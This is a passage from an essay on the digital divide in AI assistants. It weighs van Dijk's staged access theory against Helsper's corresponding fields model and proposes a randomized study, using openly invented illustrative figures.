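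Agents can also bring back the motivation barrier. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes may not want it to read their email or bank statements. Dots are two months old, so it is too early to know how many people will refuse that access, or who will delegate well.

### A material gap that keeps reopening

According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company first offered dots only on the Pro plan because they need a lot of computing power and a limited launch would help it learn how people use them. On December 2, about nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers at no extra cost and attributed the expansion to more efficient models. Lacsina reports that OpenAI was also making dots more widely available in Europe but had given no date for free users.

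Nine weeks is a short delay, and dots may eventually reach the free plan as well. But a company can close each gap and still leave a permanent one. If it introduces a new capability every T months and takes L months to bring each one to free users, subscribers will always have about

L ÷ T

capabilities that free users lack. With a new capability every three months and a delay of 12 months, subscribers are four ahead. Cutting the delay to six months would halve their lead but not remove it.

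The main gap for each capability can still move from material access to skills and usage, as van Dijk predicts. But as long as companies kept releasing new capabilities to subscribers first, a material gap would remain for AI assistants as a whole, which would count against the claim that later gaps last longest. How much this matters depends on the capabilities, since someone who only wants an assistant to explain letters may not miss any of the four.

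### What the theory still rules out

Van Dijk can answer each of these challenges because his theory already includes feedback, the effect of the technology itself and a restart with each innovation. An assistant that teaches its users or works without much instruction would count as an easier technology. In 2017 he described physical access as a continuing process of obtaining new versions and subscriptions, so he would expect a material gap to reopen.

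These answers make the order very hard to disprove. If the skills gap shrinks, the explanation is that the technology has become easier to use. If it grows, the digital divide has deepened, as van Dijk predicted. If the material gap reopens, a new innovation has restarted the sequence, and if use comes before skill, the two reinforce each other.

Feedback in van Dijk's theory also takes a longer route than directly from use to skill. A person might use a technology to get a better job, for example, and then spend the extra income on a better plan. But an evening with ChatGPT can make someone more skilled without changing their job or income. Van Dijk could call the new skill a mental resource, since he lists technical ability and motivation among those resources. Skill and motivation would then be both causes and kinds of access, which makes it difficult to say what causes what.

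Van Dijk's broader causal theory, in which unequal resources lead to unequal participation, would be wrong if everyone had the same assistant and differences in education, income and contacts remained as large as before but no longer affected who benefited. The Argentine experiment came fairly close to this result for education, but only on one task the researchers chose.

Researchers would need more precise predictions to test the order of the stages. Before collecting data, they would have to define how much skill is enough for use and what counts as a new innovation, and say roughly when each gap should be largest. The evidence for the order was already thin in 2006, when van Dijk wrote that research had validated it but cited a study still in preparation.

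### Helsper's corresponding fields

Ellen Helsper, a communication researcher at the London School of Economics, sorts digital inequality by area of life instead of by stage. Helsper (2012), in *A Corresponding Fields Model for the Links Between Social and Digital Exclusion*, distinguishes four fields of resources:

- Economic resources include income, work and education.
- Cultural resources come from belonging to groups with shared norms, for example by gender, ethnicity or religion.
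- Social resources are personal contacts and involvement in civic life.
- Personal resources include health, personality and abilities.

She expects people who are disadvantaged in one field offline to be disadvantaged mainly in the same field online. This influence works through access, skills and attitudes, which she doesn't arrange in a fixed order. Online activities improve people's lives only if they are relevant, go well, give people a sense of control and can continue over time.

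Suppose an unemployed man uses an assistant skilfully every day to write stories. In van Dijk's sequence, he has reached the last stage, though his range of uses is narrow. Helsper would consider him excluded in the economic field if he didn't also use digital technology to look for work. But she wouldn't rank job hunting above storytelling for everyone, because the value of a use depends on what a person lacks offline.

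Her model helps explain why gaps differ so much between purposes. She cites an analysis of internet users in several countries in which those with the least education were the least likely to use the internet for education and other economic purposes, even when they used it for entertainment and had similar access and skills. In Spain, people with more education similarly had a much larger relative lead in using AI for work than in using it privately.

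The model also suggests that researchers sometimes measure the wrong benefit. Helsper notes that they may expect a technology to raise school performance when its real effect is on self-esteem. The trials that gave children free computers may therefore have missed some benefits, though the lack of gains in grades would still be disappointing.

However, a 2017 article by van Deursen, Helsper and colleagues found that some uses were strongly linked to outcomes in a different field. Assistants may blur the fields further, since one conversation about losing a job can cover a CV, a benefit claim and the person's feelings. Helsper accepts that one use can belong to several fields, which is realistic but makes her model harder to disprove, much as restarts do for van Dijk's.

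The two models are compatible if van Dijk's barriers affect whether people can use an assistant and Helsper's fields affect what they use it for. They make different predictions when people have equal access, skills and motivation. In van Dijk's sequence, only a general lack of time or occasion could then hold someone back, while Helsper would still expect poorer people to lag mainly in economic uses and isolated people mainly in social ones.

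### A study that could decide

Helsper argues that evidence on how digital use changes people's lives has to come from experiments and other interventions, or from surveys that follow the same people over time. A good test of van Dijk's order would do both. Researchers could recruit adults who seldom or never use AI, including people who are rarely online, and randomly assign them to eight groups. The groups would receive every possible combination of three kinds of help, from none to all three:

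- Access would mean a paid plan, plus a device and connection for anyone who needed them.
- Training would be a course with realistic tasks in which the assistant sometimes made mistakes.
- Encouragement would be regular contact with someone who uses AI for similar problems, and a small payment for trying it.

The researchers would test participants' skills with tasks, record how they used AI and measure benefits in each of Helsper's fields. They would do this at the start and after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and compare people with different levels of education.

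Some invented numbers show what necessity predicts. Suppose that 40 percent of participants want to use an assistant, 50 percent of those have good enough access, 40 percent of those have enough skill, and half of the rest have occasion to use it. Encouragement raises the first figure to 70 percent, the paid plan raises the second to 100, and training raises the third to 70. If people benefit only after passing every barrier, the results are:

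| Help received | Share who benefit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4% |
| Access | 8% |
| Training | 7% |
| Encouragement | 7% |
| Access and training | 14% |
| Access and encouragement | 14% |
| Training and encouragement | 12% |
| All three | 24.5% |

If each kind of help worked independently, the gains of 4, 3 and 3 points would add up, and 14 percent of the last group would benefit instead of 24.5 percent. The researchers would need about 390 people per group, or about 3,100 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need twice as many to test for the difference separately at two levels of education, and more to allow for dropouts.

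This part of the study would test necessity but not order, because multiplying the same percentages in a different order gives the same result. To test order, the researchers would have to vary the timing, for example by giving some additional participants training three months before access and others access before training. If use builds skill, the second group should improve before its course begins. If people learn enough from using the assistant, the course should add little.

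The follow-up would test the other two claims, shift and persistence. If the shift claim is right, differences in skills and usage will explain a growing share of the gap in benefits among people with full access. If the persistence claim is right, those differences will take longer to halve than the gap in motivation. The random assignment would also show whether access alone makes people more motivated after a few months. If it does, motivation can follow use as well as precede it.

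Researchers can't stop the other groups from using free plans, so the study would compare better access with free access rather than with no access. The effect of access would therefore probably be smaller than in the table. The researchers would also have to record which model each participant used, since the products would change several times in two years.

If a company launched a new kind of agent during the study, the researchers could give it to a random half of the participants in each group. They could then check whether people with a year of access and training learned to delegate faster than beginners, which would indicate how much of van Dijk's sequence restarts.
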